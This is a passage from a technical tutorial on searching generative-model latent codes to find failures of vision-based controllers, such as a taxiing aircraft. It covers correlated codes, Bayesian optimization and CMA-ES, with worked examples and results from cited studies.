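Errors in the fitted codes make r look too small. Several codes may give nearly the same image, and the fit then jumps between them. If such jumps account for 10% of the variance, a true correlation of 0.95 between consecutive frames appears as 0.86. The correlation between codes two frames apart falls by the same factor, to 0.81, so dividing the two-frame correlation by the one-frame correlation recovers the true 0.95.

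The tester should also check the correlation at longer distances, because a random walk may be the wrong model. If the correlation levels off above zero, the code has a fixed part. If it falls below zero and rises again, the code is probably varying with the dashes on the runway. The aircraft's speed then determines how the code advances, and the tester only has to search over the starting point along the runway.

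There is a precedent in video generation. Ge, Nah and colleagues (2023), in *Preserve Your Own Correlation*, worked with a diffusion model, which starts from an array of random noise and removes the noise in steps until an image remains. The noise array plays the part of the latent code. They ran a trained image model backwards on real video frames to recover the noise behind each one. The noise arrays of two frames from the same video had an average cosine similarity of 0.206, compared with 0.001 for frames from different videos. (Cosine similarity is 1 for arrays that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.)

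They then trained video models with different amounts of correlation. The best setting was equivalent to r = 0.89 for the random walk and c = 0.5 for a mix of fixed and varying noise, both well above the measured 0.206. The measured value showed that the frames were related but not which setting would give the best video. A tester should likewise treat a fitted r as a starting point and check the resulting image sequences.

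### Measuring flicker

Hong and Quan (2026), in *Motion-Adaptive Temporal Attention for Lightweight Video Generation with Stable Diffusion*, used the same random walk for noise and measured its effect on frame consistency and motion magnitude. Frame consistency is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of successive frames, where CLIP is a network that turns images into vectors according to their content. Motion magnitude is the average absolute change in pixel values from one frame to the next. They trained their model at r = 0.6 and generated videos for 400 captions at each of three values of r. The last column gives the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is lower when the generated videos are better.

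| r when generating | Frame consistency | Motion magnitude | Video distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.929 | 0.158 | 108 |
| 0.6 | 0.983 | 0.040 | 92 |
| 0.85 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 140 |

At 0.85, the video is almost a still picture. It has the highest consistency but the worst quality, so high consistency alone is not the goal. The same model may do best at 0.6 only because it trained at 0.6.

Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) support that suspicion in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*. They trained small diffusion models on noise with hidden regularities and found that the models learned to use those regularities. In a test with random values in place of real images, giving such a model ordinary independent noise raised its prediction error above that of a model trained on independent noise. The model trained on independent noise did not get worse when given structured noise. The structured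 noise came from number sequences, not video, so the result is only a warning that changing r in a video model after training may make its images worse for reasons unrelated to the scene. The taxiing generator is less exposed to this problem because it makes each image separately and was not trained on sequences.

Neither of Hong and Quan's measures separates flicker from movement, which a failure search needs to do because images from a taxiing aircraft should change from one second to the next. The tester can isolate the change caused by the code by keeping the state fixed and comparing G(x_t, z_t) with G(x_t, z_{t+1}). The tester can then compute the same difference with codes fitted to recorded video. A sequence flickers if its code changes alter the image much more than the code changes from recorded video do.

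The comparison can also use the controller's output instead of pixels, because how visible a change is may not match how much it affects the steering. In the running example, independent uniform codes make the position estimate jump by 3.3 m (root mean square) from one second to the next, even if the aircraft has not moved. At r = 0.9, the jump is 1.1 m. If recorded images of a slowly taxiing aircraft never made the estimate jump by more than half a metre, both settings would be too erratic.

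### Noise that moves with the picture

Correlated noise still has the weakness illustrated by the dashes, because it ties each value to a place in the image and not to an object in the scene. *How I Warped Your Noise* (Chang, Tang et al., 2025) describes two errors that this causes in video. Independent noise makes fine detail flicker, and fixed noise makes textures stick to the screen while the objects move underneath. *Harnessing Image Diffusion Prior for Photo-Realistic Video Restoration* (2026) reproduced both errors by shifting a picture eight pixels per frame. Only noise that moved with the picture gave coherent detail.

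Moving the noise by a fraction of a pixel is harder. If a new pixel takes a share α of its value from one neighbour and 1 - α from the other, its variance falls to α² + (1 - α)², the same loss as between control points. Chang and colleagues avoid this by treating each pixel's noise as the sum of finer noise in many sub-pixels. After the movement, they add up the sub-pixels that land in each pixel and divide by the square root of their number. This keeps the variance at 1 and neighbouring pixels independent.

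In a closed loop, the vehicle's motion can supply the shifts. The search then covers only the noise in the first frame and any new noise for areas that come into view, and the vehicle's state determines the rest. This resembles a real runway, where a skid mark stays in place as the aircraft moves past it. *SyncVid* (2026) cites a method, Go-with-the-Flow, that already computes such shifts in real time to control camera motion in generated video. However, the noise array is large. Hong and Quan's model needs 4,096 noise values for each 256-by-256-pixel frame, compared with two numbers for the taxiing generator.

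### Generators that remember earlier frames

Some video generators use earlier images as well as the current state and code. The image equation then becomes

```
o_t = G(x_t, z_t, m_t)
```

where m_t is what the generator retains from the frames before. The same code can now produce different images at different points of a run, and an early code affects later images directly as well as through the vehicle's state.

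*GLAD* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates street scenes for driving. It compresses each image into an array of latent features, rescales the array and uses it in place of random noise to start the next frame. The first frame starts from random noise or, if the user wants a specific scene, from a recorded image. At every frame, the user also supplies the layout of roads and vehicles and a text description.

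Carrying the features forward reduced the Fréchet distance between generated and real single images from 20.9 to 12.6 (lower is better). When Xie and colleagues ran an object detector on the generated video, the detector's score dropped during the first two frames and then settled at about 85% of its score on real video. They note that objects are still inconsistent in fast-changing scenes.

For a failure search, Glad resembles a generator with a held code. If denoising is deterministic, the only random input is the noise in the first frame, which is about 49,000 numbers for six cameras. A tester can reduce the number of search variables by drawing a few noise arrays at random and searching only over their weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Five arrays give five weights, and every weighted combination has nearly the length of ordinary noise. The tester can also search over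 the layout and text at each frame, but changing them moves the road and the traffic, so this belongs with searches over scene settings. Rollouts are slow. Xie and colleagues report that generating a set of views takes 9.4 seconds, so 20 steps would take about three minutes.

*Enhancing Physical Consistency in Lightweight World Models* (2025) leaves more to search, because its generator starts each frame from the previous finished image plus fresh noise, which a tester could choose at every step. *FAR-Drive* (Li, Landi and colleagues, 2026) also uses fresh noise for each frame, together with a selection of earlier frames, the camera position, the road map and the surrounding vehicles. The camera position can change at every frame, so in principle a controller could drive using the generated images. The experiments were not closed-loop, however, because the camera positions came from recorded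 drives and the generated images did not affect them.

Such generators accumulate errors over long runs because each image builds on earlier ones. In training, those earlier images are usually real, but during a rollout the generator has to build on its own. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists several systems that add noise to the earlier images in training to prepare the generator for imperfect ones. Li and colleagues instead gradually blend generated images into the history, in training runs of up to 16 frames. A failure late in a run is more suspect than an early one, and a tester can check it by restarting the generator from a real image shortly before the failure.

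*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a video generator to test a fixed robot-arm controller in closed loop, starting from one real observation. After each group of actions, the generator predicts the next camera images and the robot's joint positions, and both go back to the controller. The generator therefore replaces the dynamics as well as the camera, whereas the taxiing system keeps exact equations of motion. A search could vary the first observation and the noise used to generate each new group of images, but not the actions, because the controller chooses them.

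Wang and colleagues compared average success rates for three controllers on four tasks, but did not search for failures. Across the 12 controller-task pairs, success rates in generated runs and on real robots had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other generators. This is good evidence that the generator can rank controllers, but we can infer little from it about whether a particular run that fails in the generator would also fail on a real robot.

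Training on simulated failures reduced cases in which the generator turned a missed grasp into a successful lift, but errors remain in both directions. The line that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results predicts a generated success rate of 10.5% for a controller that never succeeds in reality and 92.5% for one that always does. The generator therefore shows some of a weak controller's real failures as successes, and it adds failures for a strong controller that the real robot would not have.

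## Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization does extra computation between rollouts to model the scores, so that it needs fewer rollouts. This is useful when rollouts are slow. In *ADV3D* (2023), a study from the self-driving company Waabi, one simulated run took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor, so 100 runs took about 20 hours.

### From a few scores to the next code

The tester begins with a few rollouts at random codes. The usual model for their scores is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of any set of codes as jointly normal, with a covariance that shrinks as the codes move apart. A common choice of covariance, called the kernel, is

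```
k(z, z') = a² exp( -|z - z'|² / (2ℓ²) )
```

Here a is the standard deviation that the model assigns to a score before seeing any rollouts, and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which scores stay similar. For an untried code z, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean m and variance s²:

```
m(z)  = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
s²(z) = k(z, z) - k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)
```

The vector y lists the scores so far, K holds the covariances between every pair of tried codes, and k(z) holds the covariances between z and each tried code. The noise variance σ² can be close to zero, because the same codes always give the same rollout. The formulas assume a score of zero wherever there is no evidence, so in a failure search every unexplored code starts as a borderline case.

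An acquisition rule turns these predictions into a choice. The lower confidence bound picks the code with the smallest value of

```
m(z) - κ s(z)
```

A small κ favours codes with low predicted scores, while a large κ favours codes with uncertain predictions. The tester can find the smallest value by evaluating the two formulas many times, without any rollouts. The tester then runs the chosen code, adds its score to y, refits the model and repeats the process until a score is negative or the budget runs out.

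### One step by hand

Take the running example with one code held for the whole run, and suppose that the first three rollouts used codes of -0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. Their scores are 1.98, 2.99 and 0.97. Let ℓ be 0.4, a be 2 and the noise be zero. Neighbouring codes are then one length scale apart and have a correlation of 0.607, and the two outer codes have a correlation of 0.135. Solving the three linear equations gives the weights -0.263, 4.018 and -1.431. (The value of a cancels out of the mean.) At a code of 0.8, whose correlations with the three tried codes are 0.023, 0.216 and 0.755, the predicted score is

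```
m(0.8) = -0.263 × 0.023 + 4.018 × 0.216 - 1.431 × 0.755 = -0.22
```

The table gives the same calculation for other codes, with κ = 2. The last column shows the true scores, which are unavailable to the search.

| Code | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.8 | 0.19 | 1.68 | -3.17 | -0.54 |
| -0.6 | 0.64 | 1.12 | -1.59 | 0.47 |
| -0.1 | 2.85 | 0.27 | 2.31 | 2.99 |
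| 0.3 | 2.20 | 0.27 | 1.66 | 1.98 |
| 0.8 | -0.22 | 1.12 | -2.45 | -0.54 |

The rule picks -0.8, the code furthest from any rollout, and the aircraft fails on the fourth run. If the tester refits the model to find more failures, the bound is then lowest at 0.8, and the fifth run fails too. Testing held codes at random would take seven or eight tries on average to find one failure.

With κ below about 0.7, the rule would have picked 0.8 first. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) uses a κ that grows from 0.49 after three rollouts to 0.97 after 1,000. It also tests a second rule, which picks the code most likely to score below a target. With a target of zero, the second rule also picks 0.8, because the model's predicted chance of failure is 58% there and 46% at -0.8.

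The result depends more on the length scale. At ℓ = 0.1, the three rollouts would provide almost no information about codes 0.3 away, and the rule would rate the safe code -0.6 about the same as 0.8. In practice, the optimizer estimates ℓ from the scores, which is difficult with only three.

### Where the model breaks down on latent codes

The kernel assumes that nearby codes have similar scores. In the running example they do, because the code is a position error divided by five. In a trained generator, a small step in one direction may move a painted dash out of view, while a large step in another changes only the brightness. Two distant codes may also produce nearly the same image, and the search then runs a rollout for each because the model treats them as unrelated. A tester could instead base the kernel on the controller's outputs, by generating images for both codes at a few fixed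 states and comparing the resulting position estimates. This requires no rollouts, but equal estimates at those states would not guarantee equal outcomes.

The score may also change abruptly where a rollout switches from recovery to failure. In Julian and colleagues' taxiing tests, a run reached the edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between dashes. Suppose two codes 0.02 apart score 3 and -1. Under the kernel from the worked step, the scores of codes that close together typically differ by about 0.1, not 4. The model can fit the jump only by shortening the length scale everywhere, including regions where the score changes slowly. Ramezani and colleagues warn that ordinary Bayesian optimization yields little credible information when the score jumps or stays constant over large regions.

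Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of rollouts, so doubling the rollouts makes each refit take eight times as long. With 1,000 rollouts, one refit takes about a third of a billion multiplications, or well under a second. This is negligible next to 12-minute rollouts, but refitting can take longer than the rollouts when a small generator runs thousands of them.

Long code sequences are a bigger problem. For two random sequences of 40 numbers between -0.8 and 0.8, a length scale of 0.4 gives a correlation of about 10⁻²³, so a rollout of one gives practically no information about the other. Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit for the basic method at around ten numbers, which is enough for a held code or five control points but not for free codes.

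### Modelling the parts of the requirement separately

Some abrupt changes come from the requirement rather than the vehicle. The taxiing score is a minimum over the left and right margins, so for a held code it has a sharp peak at zero. The model in the worked step smooths out this peak, predicting 3.04 at zero with a standard deviation of 0.18, while the true score is 3.50.

In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) fit a separate Gaussian process to each part of the requirement instead of fitting one to the combined function. They compute a lower bound for each part, then combine the bounds by taking the minimum where the requirement says "and" and the maximum where it says "or". They next run the test with the lowest combined bound. On a toy problem, the maximum of a sine and a cosine, this method settled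 on the right answer in about five steps in all 15 trials. A single model of the combined function took more than 35 steps and missed the answer in five of the trials.

They also tested trained controllers on two simulated control tasks, giving each method 200 runs and repeating each comparison ten times. They searched physical parameters such as start positions and speeds, not generator codes. In the first task, which was to drive a car up a hill and had five parameters, the worst scores found averaged -0.54 with separate models, -0.39 with a single model and -0.04 with random sampling. Yet for one of the two controllers, searching with the single model found fewer failures than random sampling, so a badly fitting model can be worse than none. In the second task, which used a robot arm and had six parameters, the worst scores were much closer, at -0.128 with separate models and -0.121 with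 one.

In the running example with free codes, the score is awkward to model, but the aircraft's signed position at step 20 is a weighted sum of 19 codes. A tester who models that position needs only 19 sufficiently different rollouts to work out all the weights and then the worst sequence, whereas random sampling would need more than 100 million to find any failure. A real controller is not linear, so the tester would need more rollouts, but recording positions instead of only the minimum margin requires no extra simulation.

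Ghosh and colleagues also guarantee that the system is safe with a chosen probability if the combined lower bound is positive for every parameter setting. The guarantee depends on a known limit on how sharply each part of the requirement can vary, and nobody has such a limit for a generator and a vision network in a loop.

### Searching fewer numbers, or a smaller region

Random linear embeddings reduce the number of variables the optimizer has to search. The optimizer chooses a short vector y, and a fixed random matrix A maps it to the full code sequence Ay. Any value outside the allowed range is moved to the nearest limit. This works if only a few directions in the large space affect the score and the small space happens to include them. In the running example, a random matrix tends to give the codes mixed signs, so their effects cancel. A failure at step 11 requires the first ten codes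 to have the same sign, which happens for one in 512 random matrices if y is a single number. Holding one code and interpolating between control points are also linear embeddings, but the tester chooses them to allow sustained pushes.

The evidence for random embeddings is mixed. Ramezani and colleagues report that an earlier study found them comparable to CMA-ES, but that it used a different embedding for each problem and gave no rule for choosing one. They add that moving out-of-range values to the nearest limit makes the search test the boundary too often.

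Ghosh and colleagues tested embeddings on a problem much like searching a free code sequence. A car approaches an obstacle 5 m ahead, and the search chooses a sensor reading of the obstacle's position, between 4.5 and 5.5 m, at each of 100 time steps. With 250 runs per search and ten repeats, searching all 100 readings directly found the most collisions. Embeddings of 15 to 30 numbers did worse the more they compressed the readings, and random sampling did worst. All the collisions were slight, with the worst going 1.4 cm past the obstacle in the direct search and 0.7 cm in random sampling. The result shows that a Gaussian process can guide a search over 100 numbers. But the car's controller responded linearly to the readings, up to a limit on acceleration, which is much easier to model than a vision network's response to generated images.

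Trust-region methods search all the dimensions of the latent code, but only within a box around the best result so far. The optimizer fits its model inside the box, so the model does not have to fit jumps in the objective outside it. The box doubles in size after several improvements in a row and halves after several evaluations without one. When the box becomes too small, the search starts again elsewhere.

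Ramezani and colleagues compared this method with others on benchmark models of control systems. They searched the parameters of input signals rather than generator codes. Each method had 1,000 simulations per search and 20 searches per problem. One very simple method alternates between corners of the search space and random points, and they separated the problems it could solve from harder ones. The table gives each method's average success rate within each group.

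| Method | 13 problems that corners or random points solve | 11 harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian optimization | 97% | 16% |
| Trust regions with lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% |
| Bayesian optimization with a prior favouring edges | 93% | 40% |
| Line search, without a model | 91% | 65% |
| Corners and random points in turn | 100% | 9% |

The last row partly reflects how the groups were formed. The other rows show that trust regions help on hard problems but can miss easy failures in corners of the input space. On one neural-network problem with 12 inputs, where failures lay at the limits of some inputs, plain Bayesian optimization always succeeded, while the trust-region versions succeeded in 10% to 25% of searches. The number of inputs does not explain the difference. Plain Bayesian optimization failed every time on four of the 40-input problems but solved two others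 in averages of 6 and 13 simulations. Under the paper's rule, a 40-input search begins with 80 random simulations, so if the searches on those two problems followed it, they succeeded before any model was fitted.

Failures in the running example also lie in a corner, so a tester should run a few corner sequences before fitting a model. With a real generator, failures found in corners need extra checking. Plain Bayesian optimization tends to sample the edges of a large space because its predictions are least certain there, and Katz and colleagues found most of their generator's visible artifacts near the edge of its code range.

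Another remedy keeps the search space unchanged but uses a prior for the length scale ℓ that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This offsets the growing distance between random points. For 40 numbers, it would raise the typical value of ℓ from 0.4 to 2.5, and the correlation between two random sequences from 10⁻²³ to 0.26, the same as for two random single codes 0.65 apart. Each rollout would then help predict the scores of others again, provided the score does change slowly along most directions. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Ramezani and colleagues compared such priors, so their results do not show how much this would help in a failure search. *BEACON* (2024) instead combines Bayesian optimization with evolutionary search.

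### Changing the shape of the vehicle ahead

*ADV3D* comes closest to a search over generator codes, though it uses laser scans (LiDAR) instead of camera images. The search changes the shape of a nearby vehicle and simulates the scans that a self-driving truck would record. The shape code has five numbers, which stay fixed for the whole run. *ADV3D* uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which a collection of 3D vehicle designs varies, and three of the numbers are coordinates along these directions. The other two scale the vehicle's width and length.

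This code suits a Gaussian process better than a typical image generator's code does. The three shape coordinates enter the decoder linearly, so equal steps along one of them change the underlying shape description by equal amounts. The scans and the truck's reactions may still change abruptly, so the study uses a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the kernel in the worked step. Its length scale is 0.1 for each of the five numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, changing all five by 0.1 lowers the correlation to about 0.03, so each trial gives the model information only about very similar shapes.

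For each of 100 recorded highway scenes, the search ran 100 rollouts and used the first 11 to initialize the model. It maximized a sum of detection errors, errors in predicting other vehicles' paths, and abrupt planned movements, because the study found collisions too sparse and noisy as an objective. On one of the two driving systems, the average precision of vehicle detection fell from 88.2% to 80.1%, and the truck's average sideways acceleration rose from 0.194 to 0.265 m/s². When the search optimized shapes with the truck fixed to its recorded path, testing them with the truck driving itself gave a precision of 88.3% and an acceleration of only 0.207 m/s². These results are further evidence that the search has to score shapes in closed loop.

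The study also compared search methods. In the table, lower precision and larger path errors mean a stronger attack.

| Search | Rollouts | GPU hours | Detection precision | Path prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified vehicle | – | 0.2 | 98.7% | 4.70 |
| Grid | 243 | 47.8 | 52.7% | 5.98 |
| Random | 500 | 98.3 | 52.4% | 6.10 |
| Mixed local and global search | 100 | 19.6 | 52.4% | 6.09 |
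| Bayesian optimization | 100 | 19.6 | 50.3% | 7.87 |
| Every vehicle in the library | 746 | 146.6 | 52.7% | 7.91 |

Bayesian optimization did best or nearly best on both measures while using a fifth as many rollouts as random search. However, the figures for the unmodified vehicle match those of a single scene used elsewhere in the paper, so the comparison probably covers only that scene. The differences in precision are also small, so repeating the comparison with other random starting points could change the ranking.

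A further test supports using the five-number code. Moving the 252 vertices of a vehicle's surface mesh directly had no effect on detection until the allowed shift exceeded 20 cm. Matching the five-number code's attack took shifts of up to 1 m, and the resulting vehicles looked much less realistic. The five-number code still sometimes produced shapes with artifacts or oblong wheels, though.

### Running cheap simulations first

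Some rollouts can be cheap approximations. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, fit one Gaussian process to results from two or three simulators of increasing accuracy. Their model assumes that the score from a better simulator is a multiple of the score from the next cheaper one, plus a correction that the model also learns:

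```
score_i(z) = η_i score_{i-1}(z) + gap_i(z)
```

Before each run, the optimizer estimates how much each possible test would reduce its uncertainty about where the lowest score lies. It divides that estimate by the computation the simulator requires and picks the test and simulator with the highest ratio. It therefore prefers a simulator that needs a tenth of the computation whenever that simulator provides more than a tenth of the information. The tests begin with more runs on the less accurate simulators than on the accurate one. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes an earlier version of the method, which used hand-chosen values for the computation each simulator requires, while the 2024 study measures them. The earlier version searched environment parameters on standard control tasks and an autonomous-driving task,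 and the paper reports that it needed less computation than searches that used only the accurate simulator.

In the running example, a cheap simulation could stop after ten steps instead of 20. With a held code, the half-length score predicts the full one exactly:

```
score_20 = 1.20 score_10 - 0.71
```

This fits the model perfectly, with a constant gap. With free codes, the shortcut barely works, because a ten-step run uses only the first nine codes, which carry 12% of the total weight in the aircraft's position at step 20. Whether a short simulation helps therefore depends on how the tester lets the codes change.

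*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) uses a classifier rather than Bayesian optimization to choose between two simulators. The classifier is trained to predict whether both simulators will agree that a scenario passes or fails. An evolutionary search proposes scenarios by varying parameters such as vehicle speeds and distances. Each scenario runs on the faster simulator if the classifier predicts that agreement is likely, and on the more accurate one otherwise. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the accurate simulator confirmed, over six searches of 2.5 to 6 hours each.

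| Scenario | Cheap only | Accurate only | Predicted scores replace some runs | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On the highway, much of SimFusion's gain seems to come from mixing the simulators at all, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier. In their own comparison, SimFusion found 22% more failures there than a version that chose the simulator at random. Assuming both versions had the same time, the random one found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the accurate simulator alone. The less accurate simulator also missed failures. Among sampled scenarios that had passed in it, 20% failed in the accurate simulator for pedestrian braking and 16% on the highway.

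The faster simulators in that study would not work for a search over latent codes, because they give the driving software the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data, and a latent code has no effect without a generated image. A tester could use the image generator as the faster simulator and the reference simulator as the accurate one, but only for codes with a known counterpart in the reference simulator, such as the altitude of the sun.

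## Evolutionary search and CMA-ES

Because evolutionary search fits no model to the scores, it handles sudden jumps in the score better than a Gaussian process does, and it needs very little computation between rollouts.

### A genetic algorithm on code sequences

A plain genetic algorithm starts with, say, 20 random code sequences and runs each one. To select a parent, it draws two or three sequences at random and keeps the one with the lowest score. Crossover makes a child from two parents, usually by copying one parent's codes up to a random step and the other's from there on. Mutation then adds small random amounts to some of the child's codes. The children replace the old population, except for its best one or two sequences, which are kept unchanged.

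Crossover at a single step works poorly for video. In the running example, suppose one parent holds the code at 0.7 and the other holds it at -0.7. Both fail at step 17, on opposite sides of the runway. If the child switches from the first parent to the second at step 10, its position estimate jumps by 7 m between consecutive images, which no real camera would record. The child also gets only 3.11 m off centre, so it doesn't fail even though both parents did.

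Exchanging control points avoids the jump. With points at steps 0, 5, 10, 15 and 19, a child can take the first two from one parent and the last three from the other. Interpolation spreads the change over five steps, so the estimate shifts by 1.4 m per step instead of 7 m. A tester who uses the correlated random walk can exchange its noise terms instead of the codes. At r = 0.9, the child then moves gradually from the first parent's codes towards the second's. Averaging the parents also removes the jump, but it pulls random codes towards the middle of their range, as interpolation does.

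Some generators allow crossover to split the parents' codes by layer instead of by time. Merabishvili and colleagues used generators that accept a different code at each layer, where the early layers set coarse structure and the later ones fine detail. They blended codes at chosen layers to make single test images. For a whole run, a child could take the codes for the coarse layers from one parent and those for the fine layers from the other.

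Mutation also works better on control points than on free codes. Changing one free code by 0.4 moves the aircraft's position at step 20 by at most 0.24 m, because the controller corrects most of the effect. The same change to the control point at step 15 affects eight codes that matter and moves the aircraft 0.95 m.

### The CMA-ES equations

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) replaces crossover and hand-chosen mutations with a normal distribution over all n numbers in the search. It adapts the distribution's center, its width and the directions in which it stretches. The equations below follow Hansen's tutorial, *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016). Here λ is the population size, x_i is a candidate, and the subscript (i) marks the candidate with the i-th lowest score.

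```
x_i     = m + σ y_i,   y_i drawn from N(0, C),   i = 1 ... λ
m      ←  Σ w_i x_(i)                      (sum over the best μ)
ȳ       = Σ w_i y_(i)

path_σ ←  (1 - c_σ) path_σ + sqrt( c_σ (2 - c_σ) μ_eff ) C^(-1/2) ȳ
σ      ←  σ exp( (c_σ / d_σ) ( |path_σ| / E|N(0, I)| - 1 ) )

path_c ←  (1 - c_c) path_c + sqrt( c_c (2 - c_c) μ_eff ) ȳ
C      ←  (1 - c_1 - c_μ) C + c_1 path_c path_cᵀ + c_μ Σ w_i y_(i) y_(i)ᵀ
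```

The first line samples candidates around the mean m, with an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C that sets the distribution's shape. The second line moves the mean to a weighted average of the better half of the candidates, with the largest weight on the best one. The vector ȳ is the mean's latest step, in units of σ.

The two evolution paths are running sums of such steps. If successive steps point the same way, path_σ grows longer than it would under random selection, and σ increases because fewer, larger steps would cover the same distance. If the steps cancel, the path stays short and σ shrinks. The factor C^(-1/2) removes the stretch of the distribution, so the path's expected length does not depend on its direction.

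The last line makes successful directions more likely in the next batch. The products y yᵀ record the direction of each good candidate but not its sign, since a step and its opposite have the same product. The path_c term restores some of that information because steps that alternate in sign cancel in the path before the product is computed.

The default constants depend only on n and λ:

```
w_i    proportional to ln((λ + 1)/2) - ln i,   i = 1 ... μ,   Σ w_i = 1
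μ       = λ/2, rounded down
μ_eff   = 1 / Σ w_i²
c_σ     = (μ_eff + 2) / (n + μ_eff + 5)
d_σ     = 1 + c_σ + 2 max( 0, sqrt((μ_eff - 1)/(n + 1)) - 1 )
c_c     = (4 + μ_eff/n) / (n + 4 + 2 μ_eff/n)
c_1     = 2 / ( (n + 1.3)² + μ_eff )
c_μ     = min( 1 - c_1,  2 (μ_eff - 2 + 1/μ_eff) / ((n + 2)² + μ_eff) )
```

The full default version gives the worse half of the candidates negative weights in the covariance update, which narrows the distribution along directions that led to high scores. It also pauses the update of path_c while path_σ is unusually long. The tutorial's sample code and the worked example below leave out the negative weights.

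### Ranks instead of scores

CMA-ES uses the scores in these equations only to rank the candidates, so measuring the margin in centimetres or replacing the score with any increasing function of it does not change the search. Many of these changes would require a new length scale or noise setting in a Gaussian process. An abrupt jump in the score also affects CMA-ES only through the ranking.

Ranking cannot guide the search when scores tie. A yes/no failure signal ranks all harmless candidates equally, so if no candidate causes a failure, the mean of the search distribution drifts at random. Scores in a small population can also tie if the controller does not respond to the part of the image that the codes change. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* recommends stopping and rethinking the objective when scores are flat.

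### One generation with two control points

In the running example, the search now chooses the codes at steps 0 and 19, and the codes in between lie on a straight line. About 2% of random pairs fail, and in nearly all of them both codes are close to the same limit. The default population size for two variables is 6. The search starts with a mean of (0, 0), the identity matrix for C and a step size of 0.3 times the width of the code range, or 0.48, as the tutorial suggests. The first six draws might be the following.

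| Code at step 0 | Code at step 19 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.637 |
| -0.48 | -0.24 | 1.60 | 0.285 |
| 0.60 | -0.36 | 1.86 | 0.078 |
| -0.60 | 0.48 | 1.94 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.12 | 2.17 | 0 |
| -0.12 | 0.36 | 2.45 | 0 |

The new mean is 0.637 × (0.24, 0.60) + 0.285 × (-0.48, -0.24) + 0.078 × (0.60, -0.36), which comes to (0.06, 0.29). Its score is 2.41, down from 3.50 at the old mean.

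The mean has moved only a short way because the two best candidates push the aircraft towards opposite sides. If the second candidate had been (0.48, 0.24), which has the same score, the mean would have moved to (0.34, 0.42). The short step also gives path_σ a length of 0.72, compared with an expected 1.25, so σ drops to 0.42. The covariance matrix changes from the identity to

```
C = [ 0.82  0.05 ]
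    [ 0.05  0.95 ]
```

The second number now varies more than the first because the later codes have more influence on where the aircraft ends up. The small positive off-diagonal entry makes pairs with the same sign slightly more likely. The second candidate's two codes have the same sign, so it contributed to that entry even though it pulled the mean in the wrong direction.

The symmetry also makes mirrored sampling, a common refinement, less useful. Mirrored sampling pairs each random step y with its opposite, -y. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) includes it as an option in a toolkit with 14 interchangeable parts and over 14 million combinations. In the running example, when the search starts from a mean of zero, both members of each pair get the same score, so half the rollouts yield no information. A random starting mean avoids these ties.

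### What 500 rollouts can teach it

The default population size for CMA-ES is 4 + 3 ln n, with the logarithmic term rounded down, where n is the number of search variables. The taxiing generator's code has two numbers, so the table uses n = 2 for one code held constant, n = 10 for five control points, and n = 40 for a free code at each of 20 steps. The last two rows follow from the learning rates c_1 and c_μ.

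| | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Generations in 500 rollouts | 83 | 50 | 33 |
| Separate entries in C | 3 | 55 | 820 |
| Generations to replace 63% of C | 5 | 28 | 233 |
| Share of the initial C left after 500 rollouts | 0% | 16% | 87% |

With 40 free codes, CMA-ES hardly learns which codes should move together. Replacing most of the covariance matrix would take about 3,500 rollouts, although a problem with a single important direction needs fewer because path_c picks up that direction sooner. With five control points, 500 rollouts are enough to make the matrix useful.

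The mean can still move while C stays nearly round. Suppose the running example has 20 free codes, for which the default population is 12, and the tester scores only the left edge so that opposite pushes do not cancel. At an initial step size of 0.46, each generation then moves the aircraft's final position by about 0.78 m on average. If the codes had no limits, the mean would cross the failure line after five generations, or 60 rollouts, but the most influential code would reach 0.95. A search that keeps codes within 0.8 also has to raise the less influential ones, which takes longer.

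The default population size in CMA-ES is a minimum. *A Restart CMA Evolution Strategy With Increasing Population Size* (2005) notes that functions with many local minima may need a considerably larger population, and proposes restarting with a larger one each time. A budget of 500 rollouts allows only a few restarts. In a search over 10 numbers, running 15 generations with a population of 10 and another 15 with a population of 20 would already use 450 rollouts.

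### Starting distribution and code limits

The starting distribution should match the codes on which the generator was trained. For standard normal codes, the mean is zero, σ = 1 and C is the identity matrix. If the tester believes that codes persist from frame to frame, the initial C can instead have the entry r^k for any two codes k steps apart, as in the correlated random walk. In the running example, r = 0.9 puts the failure line less than two standard deviations away instead of five. The search then tends towards sustained pushes from the start, which it could otherwise learn to do only over thousands of rollouts.

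When codes have hard limits, moving each out-of-range code to the nearest limit and updating from the result distorts the distribution that the equations assume, and σ may grow without bound or shrink too fast. De Nobel and colleagues warn that drawing again until every code is in range can make the search stagnate near a limit. In the running example, failures lie in a corner near the limits. With a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, only about one draw in 1,600 would have all 20 codes in range.

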